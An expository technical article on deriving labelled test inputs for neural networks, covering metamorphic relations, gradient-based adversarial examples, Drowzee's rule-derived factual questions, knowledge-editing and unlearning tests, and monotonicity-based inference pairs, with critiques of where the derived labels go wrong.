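# Deriving test inputs for neural networks from existing data with rules, rewrites and solvers

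## What derived test inputs are and what they are compared with

A derived test input is a new test case for a neural network that a tester makes by applying an explicit rule to an existing input. A neural network is a program whose behaviour comes from numbers fitted to examples rather than instructions somebody wrote, so testers learn about it mainly by running it and looking at its answers. The existing input, called the *seed*, may be a photograph with a caption, a question with a known answer, a short piece of code or a row of a table. The rule changes the seed and also determines something about the correct answer for the new input, so nobody has to work that answer out from scratch.

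### Why correct answers are expensive

A test needs an input and a way to decide whether the output is right, which software engineers call an *oracle*. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, traces the term to a 1978 paper by William Howden. It defines an oracle as a function that takes a record of what the tester did and how the system responded, and returns true or false. The function may be partial and return nothing for some records. The paper also defines an ideal oracle, the "ground truth", which always gives the right verdict but which testers almost never have. The oracle problem is the difficulty of finding a workable substitute.

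For a network that answers questions or sorts inputs into categories, the usual substitute is a set of *labels*, which are correct answers attached to inputs in advance, mostly by people. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, point out that fresh text for testing a language model is abundant, while human-labelled text is scarce and costly. Labelling even a simple image can take several human judgements. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) showed each altered image of a single handwritten digit to a group of people and accepted a new label only if more than 70% of the group agreed on it.

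Correct answers may be unavailable as well as expensive. Zhang, Harman and colleagues (2019) observe in *Machine Learning Testing* that people often build learning systems because they lack the answers. With current language models, expected answers are also hard to write. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2026) note in *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* that many tasks have several acceptable answers and that the same prompt can produce different ones from run to run. Comparing outputs with one expected text would then fail good answers along with bad ones.

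### The four parts of a derivation rule

Consider a program that finds the shortest route between two points on a large map. Checking one answer directly means comparing it with an enormous number of other routes. Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998), in *Metamorphic Testing*, proposed running the program a second time with the two points exchanged. Their proposal contains everything that a derivation rule needs:

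- **Seed:** a map, a starting point and a destination.
- **Condition of use:** every road on the map runs in both directions.
- **Operation:** exchange the starting point and the destination.
- **Implication:** the shortest distance stays the same, although the program may return a different route of equal length.

The condition is the part testers most easily forget. On a map with one-way streets, the operation can still be applied, but the implication is false. A rule is *sound* if it never attaches a wrong label or a false relation to an input it produces, and soundness usually depends on how carefully someone has stated the condition.

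Rules differ in what they imply about the correct output. A *label-preserving* rule keeps the correct answer the same. For example, adding a sentence about the weather to a news report does not change who won the election it describes. A *label-changing* rule changes the answer in a known way, such as by inserting "not" into a true statement to make it false. Other rules determine only how two outputs should compare. If a tester adds a sentence of praise to a film review, a model that scores how positive reviews are should give the longer version a higher score, but the rule does not determine what that score should be.

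If nobody has checked whether the seed statement is true, adding "not" to it produces a statement with no known label. The tester knows only that the two correct answers are opposites, but that is enough to catch a model that answers "true" to both.

Cho and colleagues compiled a catalogue of 191 such relations for language tasks from 44 papers. Most require equivalent outputs. A smaller group requires only that the outputs differ, for instance after the tester replaces a word with its antonym. This requirement determines the new answer to a yes-or-no question, but it rules out only one answer when three or more are possible.

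Whether a rule is valid also depends on the task. Zheng and colleagues use the pair "The movie is good" and "The movie is excellent", which should both count as positive when the only options are positive, neutral and negative. On a five-star scale, replacing "good" with "excellent" would probably be unsound, since "excellent" is stronger praise.

### Metamorphic relations

Software testers call a required link between several inputs and their correct outputs a *metamorphic relation*. Let *f* be the function that the system ought to compute, X the set of possible inputs and Y the set of possible outputs. Chen, Kuo and colleagues (2018), in *Metamorphic Testing*, define a metamorphic relation as a necessary property of *f* over two or more inputs and their outputs, which they write as

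R ⊆ Xⁿ × Yⁿ, with n ≥ 2.

Here Xⁿ contains all sequences of *n* inputs and Yⁿ all sequences of *n* outputs, and R picks out the combinations that the property allows. Many relations split into a part about inputs and a part about outputs, and then an "if … then" is easier to read. For the sine function:

if x₂ = π − x₁, then sin(x₂) = sin(x₁).

The value x₁ is the seed and x₂ is the derived input; the testing literature calls them the source input and the follow-up input. The fact that −1 ≤ sin(x) ≤ 1 is not a metamorphic relation, because it concerns one input at a time. Checking this bound would catch a program that returned 7 but not one that returned 0.3 instead of 0.8.

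*Metamorphic Testing and Beyond* (Chen, Kuo and colleagues, 2004) gives an example using the relation sin x = sin(180° − x). A program returns 0.8415 for the sine of 57.3°. The tester has no table of sines to check this against, so runs the program again on 180° − 57.3° and gets 0.8402. The two results should be equal, so the program is faulty, though the comparison doesn't show which output is wrong. Equal results would not have shown that the program was correct, since satisfying a metamorphic relation is necessary for correctness but seldom sufficient. A program that returned 0 for every angle, for example, would satisfy this one.

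Testers therefore use several relations together. The same 2004 paper describes a faulty sine program that gave correct results for the five angles whose sines people commonly know (0, π/6, π/4, π/3 and π/2). The testers then used these angles as seeds for ten relations, and whether a derived input exposed the fault depended on both the seed and the relation. The program violated two relations when the seed was 0 and seven when it was π/2. It violated one relation for all five seeds and two relations for none.

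The name and the method go back to the 1998 report. Testers of numerical programs had already checked outputs against identities, but Chen, Cheung and Yiu started from the complaint that testers threw away tests a program had passed. They argued that a passed test contains information that can guide the next one.

Their first example is a search for the number 25 in the sorted list 4, 6, 10, 15, 18, 25, 40. The program correctly reports position 6, but it has a bug that makes it skip one entry too many when it moves to the upper half of the list. The tester then searches for the neighbours of 25, which are 18 and 40. Because the list is sorted and the first search found 25 at position 6, the correct positions are 5 and 7, but the program finds neither number. In this case the rule supplied full labels and not just a relation, with almost no extra work. The report also recommended the method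 for cases where no oracle exists, which later became its best-known use.

Two features of the general definition matter for neural networks. First, a derived input may depend on the system's output for the seed. For example, if a program returns a shortest route from *a* to *b* that passes through *c*, the shortest distances from *a* to *c* and from *c* to *b* must add up to the distance it gave for *a* to *b*. Second, the relation can be something other than equality. Chen and colleagues (2018) give the example of a database query that returns every record meeting at least one of several conditions. If one condition is removed, the new results must be a subset of the old ones.

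### Following the gradient

The best-known way of making test inputs for neural networks uses none of this. It treats the input as a list of numbers, such as the brightness values of an image, and shifts those numbers in the direction that most increases the model's error. The result is a *gradient-based adversarial example*. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced a version that takes a single step:

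x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

The seed is *x*, its label is *y*, and θ stands for the model's internal numbers, which stay fixed. L is the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer moves away from *y*. The gradient, ∇ₓL, has one entry per pixel value, which gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that value increased slightly. The "sign" function replaces each positive entry with +1, each negative entry with −1 and each zero with 0. The size of the step is ε (epsilon). If three pixel values have gradient entries 0.8, −0.1 and 0.02, and ε is 0.007, the first and third values rise by 0.007 and the second falls by 0.007. The calculation takes little computation because it needs only one backward pass through the network.

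*Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) gives a related formula for steering the model towards a chosen wrong answer *t*. The tester computes the loss for *t* instead of *y* and subtracts the step.

Such tiny changes can have a large combined effect because there are many of them and they all move the output in the same direction. In a linear model with *n* inputs and an average weight of magnitude *m*, the step changes the output by ε·*m*·*n*. With 150,000 pixel values and ε = 0.007, that is 1,050 times the average weight magnitude. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out, which is why Goodfellow and colleagues considered random noise a poor way to find or prevent such errors.

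The formula does not give the correct answer for x′, so the tester copies *y* from the seed, assuming that so small a change cannot alter it. For ordinary photographs, the justification is that an image with 8 bits per value cannot record differences smaller than 1/255 of the full range, so a sensible classifier should ignore them. The same paper used ε = 0.25, far above this threshold, on images of handwritten digits. Its looser justification there was that the images are almost purely black and white and people can still read them after the change.

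Tramèr and colleagues state the assumption and show where it fails. They turned an image of a 3 into what people read as a 5 by changing 20 pixels. In another trial, they altered digits by hand, changing each pixel by at most 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, a limit that researchers had used when certifying models as robust. People read the altered digit differently in 88% of cases. A model that kept its old answer on those images would have passed the usual test despite being wrong. The work dates from 2020, but better models do not make the finding obsolete because it concerns how people read images.

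The same paper proves that finding a measure of distance that fixes this is at least as hard as solving the classification problem itself. If a measure always placed images with the same label closer together than images with different labels, one could correctly label any new image by finding its nearest labelled neighbour.

### Noise, blur and brightness

Pixel-level generation does not depend on the model. The tester picks a type of damage and a severity, and applies it to the whole image. *BRUCE*, a 2026 benchmark for models that answer questions about images, writes this as x_p = T_p(x, s), where operator T of type *p* acts on image *x* at severity *s*. Its types include blur, low contrast, cropping and rotation.

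Noise adds a random amount to each pixel value, much as a camera does in poor light. Blur mixes each pixel with its neighbours and so removes fine detail, as a badly focused lens does. A brightness change makes the whole image lighter or darker. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) applied 15 types of damage, at five severities each, to a standard set of photographs. They wanted to estimate a classifier's average accuracy on the kind of damage that cameras and weather produce. A gradient-based test instead looks for the worst case within a fixed limit. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026) still uses the average-case approach, applying noise, blur, weather effects and colour changes at low, middle and high severity to current vision-language models.

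Here too, the derived input takes its label from the seed, on the assumption that the change leaves the label correct. That assumption is reasonable for a slightly darker photograph of a dog. It is weaker when heavy fog is added, and weaker still when the test includes a question, because a crop can remove the object the question is about.

### One changed word in a list of facts

With text, the small-change assumption can fail on a single word. The following example is a shortened version of one in Gaskell, Miao and colleagues (2022), in *Logically Consistent Adversarial Attacks for Soft Theorem Provers*. A model reads two facts and two rules:

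- Mark is smart.
- Sarah is tall.
- If Mark is smart, then John is tall.
- Tall people are nice.

A model is asked whether "John is nice" is true or false, given a list that includes these lines: Mark is smart; if Mark is smart, then John is tall; if John is tall, then John is nice. The correct answer is true. A tester who wants a slightly different input then replaces the first line with "Mark is intelligent". In this task, a statement counts as false unless the list establishes it, and no line connects "intelligent" with "smart", so it no longer follows that John is tall or nice. The correct answer is now false, and a tester who copied the old label would mark a model wrong for reasoning correctly.

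The new label is right by the rules of the task, but less clearly right in ordinary conversation, where English speakers may treat the two words as the same. Most near-synonyms are less close in meaning than this pair. If "Sarah is tall" becomes "Sarah is big", an ordinary reader would also hesitate to conclude that Sarah is nice.

An inference rule instead derives a new input from existing statements. From "Mark is smart" and "If Mark is smart, then John is tall", it yields "John is tall". The tester can then ask whether John is tall, with the label true, or whether John is not tall, with the label false. The derivation also shows that the answer depends on the line about Mark but not the line about Sarah, so the tester knows that editing the line about Mark could change the answer.

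Even then the tester has to consider the whole list. The original example also has the rule "Anyone who is not happy is smart". Nothing establishes that Mark is happy, so by the convention he is not. This rule therefore makes him smart even after the word swap, and John is again tall and nice. Gaskell and colleagues overlook this second route when they use the full list to illustrate how a synonym breaks a conclusion. For edits whose effects are this hard to follow by eye, their method passes the edited list to a solver, a program that computes what follows from it.

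## Deriving new questions from known facts

Drowzee, a program for testing language models, infers new facts from those stated in an encyclopedia and asks models about them. It aims to find fact-conflicting hallucinations, which are fluent answers that contradict established facts. Li, Li and colleagues (2024) tested six models this way in *Drowzee*. In *Detecting LLM Fact-conflicting Hallucinations Enhanced by Temporal-logic-based Reasoning*, Li, Song and colleagues (2025) added three models and a set of questions about time.

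### From an encyclopedia to a question

The seeds are *triples*, facts made up of a subject, a relation and an object. For example, "Barack Obama was born in Honolulu" becomes place_of_birth(barack_obama, honolulu). The testers took 1,647,206 triples about 54,483 people, places and things from Wikipedia and its companion database Wikidata. The triples cover nine domains, including health, history and mathematics.

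The testers load the triples into Prolog, a programming language in which a program is a set of facts and rules, and running it means asking what follows from them. Drowzee has four basic rules:

- **Negation** reverses a relation. Richard Brautigan influenced the novelist Haruki Murakami, so "Brautigan did not influence Murakami" is false.
- **Inverse** swaps subject and object and adjusts the relation to match. From influence_by(murakami, brautigan) it produces influence(brautigan, murakami).
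- **Symmetry** swaps subject and object and keeps the relation. Murakami is a different person from the judo champion Haruki Uemura, so Uemura is a different person from Murakami.
- **Transitivity** joins two triples that share a middle term. Murakami is in Kyoto and Kyoto is in Japan, so Murakami is in Japan.

The testers can also chain rules together, for example to work out whether Murakami and Bob Dylan have ever won the same award.

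A template turns each new triple into a yes-or-no question, such as "Is it true that [subject] and [object] share [relation]?", and a language model tidies the wording. The prompt requires the model under test to begin its answer with "yes", "no" or "I don't know" and then list the facts it used.

That list is useful because a model can reach the right answer by accident. One question was whether General Dmitry Karbyshev and the physicist Louis Bernacchi took part in the same war. Both served in the First World War, so the answer is yes. Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, answered yes, but it reasoned in part that Karbyshev was born in 1960 and was therefore alive during the Second World War.

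### Questions about time

The 2025 version attaches years to events and builds questions in metric temporal logic, a notation for what holds a given number of years from now. One question is whether, as of 1800, the Victorian era comes within 40 years, meaning that the era is under way at some point between now and 40 years from now. The database dates the era from 1837 to 1901. The statement is therefore true from 1797, 40 years before the era begins, through 1901, the era's last year, so the answer for 1800 is yes.

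Suppose an event lasts from year *s* to year *e*, and a question covers a window from *a* to *b* years ahead. The event occurs at some point in the window for every starting year from *s* − *b* to *e* − *a*. It covers the whole window for every starting year from *s* − *a* to *e* − *b*. For example, the Victorian era covers the whole window from 30 to 50 years ahead for starting years from 1807 to 1851. For 1800 the answer is no, because the window starts in 1830, before the era began.

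Other operators express "next year", "until", "not", "and" and "or", and the program can nest them. The calculation gives every year for which a statement is true, so the testers can choose years inside or outside that range to get questions with either answer.

The English wording doesn't always match the formula. The template asks whether an event "finally happened" within a window. Under the formula, the Victorian era "finally happened" within 40 years of 1890, although it had begun long before. A model that reads "finally happened" as "began" would get this question wrong even if its history and arithmetic were correct.

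### Grading the reasoning

Drowzee counts "I don't know" as correct. For any other response, it extracts triples from the model's stated reasoning and arranges them as a graph, with people and things as nodes and relations as edges. It builds a second graph from the facts behind the question and compares the two using Jaccard similarity, the number of items the graphs share divided by the number of distinct items in both:

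J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

An edge score below 0.8 counts as an inference error and a node score below 0.8 as a knowledge error, and a response can have both. After setting aside refusals, the published algorithm does not use the "yes" or "no" answer, so the reported error rates are not simply the share of wrong answers. The measure also penalises extra detail. If the derivation uses four relations and a model lists all four plus two others that are true but unnecessary, the edge score is 4/6, or about 0.67, and Drowzee records a hallucination.

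The evidence for this judge is thin. Li and colleagues chose the 0.8 threshold by examining 270 responses, 30 from each domain, and report that it classified all of them correctly. From this they estimate a reliability of 99.6% (271/272), using Laplace's formula, which puts the chance of another success after *n* successes in *n* trials at (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). But the formula assumes that the trials are a fair sample of later cases, and Li and colleagues used these same trials to set the threshold. They also report a perfect score on 100 manually verified cases, compared with 97% for FActScore, which checks a text one claim at a time. That is better evidence if none of the 100 cases came from the original 270.

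### What the tests found

The nine models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o, two sizes each of Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, Mistral 7B and Mixtral 8x7B. On 7,200 questions that needed no reasoning about time, error rates ranged from 24.7% for GPT-4 to 59.8% for the weakest model, with GPT-4o at 28.1% and GPT-3.5 at 42.1%. On 1,800 questions about time, error rates ranged from 16.7% to 39.2%. All nine models date from 2023 or 2024, so these figures are a poor guide to current models.

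A typical question about time needs one or two well-known dates and some subtraction, whereas the other set of questions includes many obscure facts about astronomy and mathematics. The lower rates on questions about time therefore do not show that the models reasoned better about time than about other things.

Li and colleagues attribute about half of the errors on the 7,200 questions to faulty inference and 42% to wrong knowledge, with some overlap, and conclude that weak reasoning was the main cause. The split is too uncertain to rank the two causes with much confidence. GPT-4 helped sort the errors, and when the researchers reviewed 100 of its decisions, they found about 71% correct. Edges and nodes are also a rough guide to the cause of an error. If a model states that Dylan declined a prize he accepted, the person and the prize (the nodes) match but the relation (the edge) is wrong,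 so a false belief counts as faulty inference.

### When the rules give wrong answers

A wrong label raises the measured error rate just as a wrong answer does. Transitivity triggered more apparent hallucinations than any other rule in the 2024 tests, and chains of rules triggered the most in the 2025 tests. The researchers take this as a sign that the rules work well, but a rule that often produced false labels would look equally effective.

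Negation shows the danger most clearly. In the 2024 version, a triple in the database makes its own negation false, which is safe as long as the triple is true. The 2025 version defines negation differently:

not_related(S, O) :- the database does not contain related(S, O).

This is a *closed-world assumption*, which treats everything missing from the database as false. It is harmless in a puzzle that adopts it as a rule, like the one about Mark and John, but unsafe for questions about the real world, because no database is complete. In *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024) found cases where Wikidata listed country B as a neighbour of country A but not A as a neighbour of B. Drowzee's negation rule would then label "B does not border A" as true, and a model that correctly answered that B borders A would fail the test.

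A tester can safely infer that a statement is false if it contradicts a recorded value for a property that can have only one. A person has only one date of birth, for example, so a recorded date rules out all others. But a person can have several siblings, employers or awards, so a missing entry doesn't prove a statement false unless the tester knows that the list is complete.

Whether a relation is symmetric or transitive depends on its meaning. The 2025 paper permits both rules for relations expressed as noun phrases, and its examples include "place of birth" and "genre". Applying symmetry to "place of birth" would make Barack Obama the birthplace of Honolulu. The 2024 paper describes a dictionary of relations that remain true when their subject and object are swapped, which would prevent this error. A tester needs a similar list for transitivity and cannot derive it from grammar. "Located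 in" is transitive, but "has similar symptoms to" is not, because one disease may share a fever with a second, and the second may share a rash with a third, while the first and third have no symptoms in common.

One Drowzee question asks whether Crohn's disease, which affects the gut, and Huntington's disease, which affects the brain, could share similar symptoms and signs, and gives the answer as yes. The 2025 paper then replaces "similar" with "different" and reverses the answer to no. This reversal is unsound because two diseases can share a few symptoms and still have different symptoms overall, so the answer to both questions could be yes. The 2024 version asks whether the symptoms are "totally different", which is much closer to a true opposite.

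Even a sound rule carries over errors from its seed facts. The 2024 paper illustrates negation with a triple stating that Murakami won the 2016 Nobel Prize in Literature, from which it infers that "Murakami did not win" is false. Murakami has never won the prize, and the paper's opening example of a hallucination is the claim that he did.

### What the soundness theorem covers

The 2025 paper includes a theorem that its temporal rules are sound and complete. Soundness means that if the Prolog program returns a range of years, the statement holds in all of them. Completeness means that the program finds every year in which the statement holds. Here "holds" is defined relative to the database, H, so an event is under way in year *t* if H contains a dated entry for it whose range includes *t*. The theorem therefore establishes that two ways of calculating from H agree, but not that H is correct.

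If H wrongly gave 1830 as the start of the Victorian era, the program would return 1790 to 1901 for the 40-year question and would label "yes" as correct for 1795, even though the theorem would still hold. Missing entries still cause wrong answers, because the program answers "not" questions with every year from 1 to 2024 outside the recorded ranges.

Some of the dates in H are also approximate by design, because the program dates a relation by the start and end of its subject or object. If a soldier joined the Second World War in 1942 and the program used the dates of the war, it would record his service as starting in 1939.

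As printed, the rules also require each continuous period to be a single entry. Suppose H lists the Victorian era as two entries, 1837–1870 and 1871–1901. By the paper's definition, the era fills the ten years after 1865, but the rule handles each entry separately and returns 1837–1860 and 1871–1891, which leaves out 1865. The program would have to merge adjoining entries first for the completeness claim to hold.

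### Testing what follows from an edited fact

Li and colleagues also tried to repair the hallucinations they found with *knowledge editing*, which changes a model's answer about a particular fact without retraining the model. Adding about 150 missing facts clearly improved the models, but with more than 1,000 they began to produce a lot of meaningless text. Inference rules can test the edits, because changing one fact should change the answers to other questions.

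Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) built a test set called RippleEdits on this idea in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*. They wrote rules and question templates for 54 Wikidata relations. For each edit to a model's knowledge, they derived questions whose answers should change and others whose answers should stay the same. For example, if an edit gives the musician Prince a new brother, the brother should also have Prince as a sibling, and Prince should keep his existing sister. The researchers used only edits that had succeeded and questions the model had answered correctly beforehand, so a failure usually indicated a problem with the edit rather than a gap in the model's earlier knowledge.

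Three editing methods averaged between 38% and 66% accuracy on models from GPT-2 to the first LLaMA. Accuracy varied widely with the edited fact. After edits by ROME, which adjusts the weights in one layer of a model, GPT-J answered 53.8% of the logical questions correctly when the edits were about randomly chosen subjects, but only 5.5% when they were about popular ones. Putting the new fact in the prompt, after the words "Imagine that", worked better overall than changing the weights.

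Invented facts make it harder to determine the correct answer. One rule in RippleEdits states that siblings have the same mother, so giving Prince a new brother would change Prince's mother to the brother's. Elsewhere, the paper gives Prince's mother as an example of a fact that a new sibling should leave unchanged. Logic alone cannot determine which is right, since the edit could equally change the brother's mother or make the two half-brothers. The researchers checked 200 questions by hand and found them all "sound", meaning that each question made sense, for example by having a person rather than a city as someone's sibling. They did not check whether the answers followed from the edits.

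*MQuAKE* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2023) linked facts into chains of two to four steps. In one chain, Andrew Stanton created the film *WALL-E*, Stanton works for Pixar, and Pixar has its headquarters in Emeryville. The answer to "In which city is the headquarters of the employer of *WALL-E*'s creator?" is Emeryville. One edit makes James Watt the film's creator. Watt worked for the University of Glasgow, and a second edit moves that university's headquarters to Beijing, so the correct answer becomes Beijing.

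After editing with ROME, GPT-J could recall 88.3% of the new facts but answered only 7.4% of the chained questions. Before editing, it had answered 40.5% of the original versions. Prompting it to reason step by step raised the score after editing to 19.9%, about half its score before editing. The scoring was generous because a correct answer to any one of three wordings counted.

Many of MQuAKE's labels later turned out to be wrong when testers applied all the edits together, a common way to use the test, because an edit for one question could change a fact in another question's chain. *DeepEdit* (2024) found that these conflicts made the labeled answers wrong for 998 questions in a set of 3,000. Each answer was correct when a tester applied only that question's edits. MQuAKE's creators corrected the set in September 2024.

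In later work, *ChainEdit* (2025) uses logical rules to extend an edit to related facts, and calls logical generalisation the hardest type of ripple effect. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) separates 240 two-step questions in which the edited fact comes first from 359 in which it comes second. It also tests each step alone, so a tester can tell whether the model lost a fact or failed to combine two that it still had. The paper again uses GPT-J, a 2021 model.

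### Recovering a deleted fact

*Unlearning* methods try to remove a fact from a model, for example to protect someone's privacy. A test that asks only for the deleted fact can miss other ways of reaching it. Wu and colleagues give the example of a model that has forgotten that Wyatt Ross is Camila Flores's child. If it can still report that Wyatt's father is Xavier Ross and that Camila's husband is Xavier Ross, anyone can work out the rest from this rule:

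(X, husband, Z) ∧ (Y, father, Z) → (X, child, Y)

To define proper removal, they use the *deductive closure* of a set of facts K under a set of rules R, written Ω(K, R). This is the smallest set that contains K and to which the rules can add nothing new. If U is the set of facts that the method has removed, then the target *k* is deeply unlearned when

*k* ∉ Ω(K ∖ U, R).

Here K ∖ U is what remains after the removal. In the example, deleting either supporting fact along with the target blocks this route, although the model may still have others.

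The rule about husbands and fathers fails for stepchildren, and real databases have the gaps described above. Wu and colleagues avoided both problems by inventing 100 people, with 400 family relationships, 300 biographical facts and 48 rules, and training four models on them. They tried to remove 55 facts, one at a time, with four unlearning methods. They measured how much of the necessary set each method removed (recall) and how many of the other facts survived (accuracy). No method averaged at least 0.8 on both. The highest accuracy at a recall of 0.8 or more was 0.77, so removing one fact also removed nearly a quarter of the others.

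Those models were small and predate 2025. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025) applies the idea to real-world knowledge and uses a strong language model to try to infer the deleted fact. In its example, a model has lost the fact that Mount Fuji is a volcano but retains the facts that the mountain has a summit crater and that volcanic activity forms craters. Inferring from these that Mount Fuji is a volcano is reasonable but not strictly valid, since meteorites also make craters.

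In *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested two models, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma4-31B, on facts from the Harry Potter books. A model that no longer states that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings may still state that they have the same parents. For each model, the researchers chose 100 facts to delete and looked for chains of other facts that supported them. They compared three choices of what to delete, one of which was a *minimum cut*. This is the set of facts with the lowest total weight that breaks every chain the search found, where a fact has more weight if the model's confidence in it is higher.

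The table gives results for one of the five unlearning methods. "Chains broken" runs from 0 (the supporting chains were not weakened) to 1 (they were completely broken). "Nearby facts kept" is the share of related questions that the model answered the same way as before unlearning.

| Facts deleted | Qwen: chains broken | Qwen: nearby facts kept | Gemma: chains broken | Gemma: nearby facts kept |
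|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targets only | 0.555 | 0.948 | 0.387 | 0.926 |
| Targets and all supporting facts | 0.947 | 0.613 | 0.999 | 0.196 |
| Targets and a minimum cut | 0.883 | 0.891 | 0.583 | 0.844 |

The minimum cut broke most of the chains in Qwen with modest side effects, but left many intact in Gemma. The score for broken chains means little unless side effects are measured too. When two other methods were used to delete all the supporting facts, Gemma scored a perfect 1.000 for broken chains, but its scores for nearby facts and general reasoning both fell to zero.

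These tests also have weaker labels than the ones with invented families. A language model classifies whether a chain supports the target, rather than a fixed rule, so any misclassification becomes an error in the test. The score depends on the tested model's answers to questions about each supporting fact, and does not directly measure whether the model can still combine those facts. The method also became less effective as the number of deletions grew. On Qwen, the average score for broken chains fell from 0.99 with 50 targets to 0.73 with 200. Wang and colleagues think this may be partly because the search missed more of the chains that supported the additional targets.

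## Changing words where grammar or meaning fixes the answer

"Every dog barked" implies "every poodle barked". When grammar determines how a change of words affects the truth of a sentence, a tester can derive labelled tests without a database. Most of these tests use *natural language inference*, a task in which a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis.

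### Narrower and broader terms

If a tester replaces "dog" in "every dog barked" with a narrower term, such as "poodle", the new sentence follows from the original. It does not follow if the new term is broader, such as "animal", because other animals may have been silent. The reverse is true for "barked", so "every dog made a noise" follows but "every dog barked loudly" does not.

Linguists call this property *monotonicity*. Let S[A] be a sentence with the term A in some position, and let B be a broader term that covers everything A covers. Then:

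- in an *upward* position, S[A] implies S[B];
- in a *downward* position, S[B] implies S[A].

The words around a position determine its direction. This table is a shortened version of one by Yanaka, Mineshima and colleagues (2019), in *Can neural networks understand monotonicity reasoning?*

| Word | "dog" in "… dog(s) barked" | "barked" |
|---|---|---|
| every, all | downward | upward |
| some, a few | upward | upward |
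| no, few | downward | downward |
| most | neither | upward |
| exactly (one, two …) | neither | neither |

When one of these words is within the scope of another, their effects multiply, with an upward effect counted as +1 and a downward effect as −1. In "not every dog barked", "every" and "not" both have a downward effect on "dog". The product is (−1) × (−1) = +1, so the position is upward and "not every animal barked" follows. "Every" has an upward effect on "barked" and "not" has a downward one, so the product is (+1) × (−1) = −1, the position is downward, and "not every dog barked loudly" follows.

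Once a program has marked the directions, each position yields one pair labelled "follows" and one labelled "does not follow". The first label can be proved, but the second is only assumed, because the new sentence may be true for another reason. For example, "animal" is in an upward position in "every poodle is an animal", so replacing it with the narrower "dog" gives a pair labelled "does not follow". But "every poodle is a dog" does follow, because the meaning of "poodle" makes it true in every situation.

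The same care applies when the seed is already a labelled pair. A premise that contradicts a hypothesis also contradicts any narrower hypothesis and implies the original hypothesis's negation. *NatLogAttack* (2023) uses such relations to derive both label-preserving and label-changing inputs. Narrowing a hypothesis that the premise implies is less predictable, because the narrower hypothesis may still follow. For example, "a poodle barked" implies both "an animal barked" and the narrower "a dog barked".

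### Building the MED test set

Yanaka and colleagues used monotonicity to build the Monotonicity Entailment Dataset (MED). A program parsed ordinary sentences and marked each phrase as upward or downward, and 128 crowd workers then made marked phrases more specific. This produced 15,339 sentence pairs, which were labelled by the monotonicity rule as "follows" for downward positions and "does not follow" for upward ones.

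Three other workers judged each pair, with "unnatural" as a third option. All three agreed with the rule's label on only 3,354 pairs, or 22%. For about half the pairs, at most one did. Not all of the disputed labels were wrong. Some rewrites made no sense, such as one worker's change of "Tom doesn't live in Boston" to "Tom doesn't live in yes". People also resist some valid inferences. "I saw a dog" strictly implies "I saw a dog or a small cat with green eyes", but few people would draw that conclusion.

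The researchers kept the pairs with unanimous agreement. Where they judged it possible, they also swapped premise and hypothesis and reversed the label. This can produce wrong labels, as in a published example where "He approached the boy reading a book" supposedly follows from "He approached the boy reading a magazine", although a magazine is not normally a book. The workers only made phrases more specific, so the original pair must have changed "book" to "magazine" and been labelled "does not follow". That label was correct, but the reversed label would be correct for the swapped pair only if magazines were a kind of book.

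The finished set has 5,382 pairs, including 1,314 from linguistics publications and older test sets. It has since been used to check programs that mark direction, including one described in *How Much Human Label Variation Does Formal Semantic Structure Explain?* (2026). That program matches MED's direction at the edited position on 88.3% of pairs. On 415 pairs (7.7%), it gives the opposite direction, which would reverse the label of a derived input. Its developers revised the program twice against MED, so it may do worse on new text.

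For some words, the correct answer is not settled. *Selection Shapes the Boundary* (2026) notes that linguists disagree about "only" and "many". If "many" means a large number, then "many nurses work nights" implies "many people work nights". If "many" means a large share, the inference fails, because nurses are a small part of the population.

### What MED showed in 2019

The MED results from 2019 are dated, but they show the kind of fault these pairs can expose. BERT, a language model from 2018, scored 82.7% on upward pairs and 22.8% on downward pairs after training on MultiNLI, a large set of inference examples. Always giving the more common answer would have scored 63.3% on the downward pairs.

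The errors suggest that BERT uses a shortcut, treating the shorter sentence as one that follows from the longer. This often works in upward positions, because dropping words usually makes a statement broader. It fails there when "or" is added, since "every man sang" implies the longer "every man sang or danced". BERT got only 4.2% of upward pairs with "or" right, but 80.4% of downward pairs with "or", where the shorter sentence does follow from the longer one.

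Yanaka and colleagues found only 77 downward inferences in the MultiNLI training set. When they added about 36,000 examples generated with monotonicity rules, BERT's downward score rose to 70.3%, but its upward score fell to 76.0%. Its score on downward pairs with "or" fell by half, to 40.6%. The extra training therefore seems to have partly replaced one shortcut with another.

### Newer models

Basmov, Goldberg and Tsarfaty (2023), in *Simple Linguistic Inferences of Large Language Models (LLMs)*, tested early chat models on two samples of 100 MED pairs. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 did best on the pairs labelled "follows", getting 70% right. The March version did best on the other sample, with 88%. Because a different version led on each sample, part of the difference between them was a general tendency to favour one answer.

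The same researchers derived further inputs by placing the premise inside a longer sentence. "She realized that a balloon hit a light post" still implies that something hit a light post, because people can only realise what is true, but "I suspect a balloon hit a light post" does not. With phrases like "she realized that", the OpenAI models answered "follows" more often, whether or not it was correct. This raised their scores on some sets of pairs and lowered them on others, a difference that a single average would not show.

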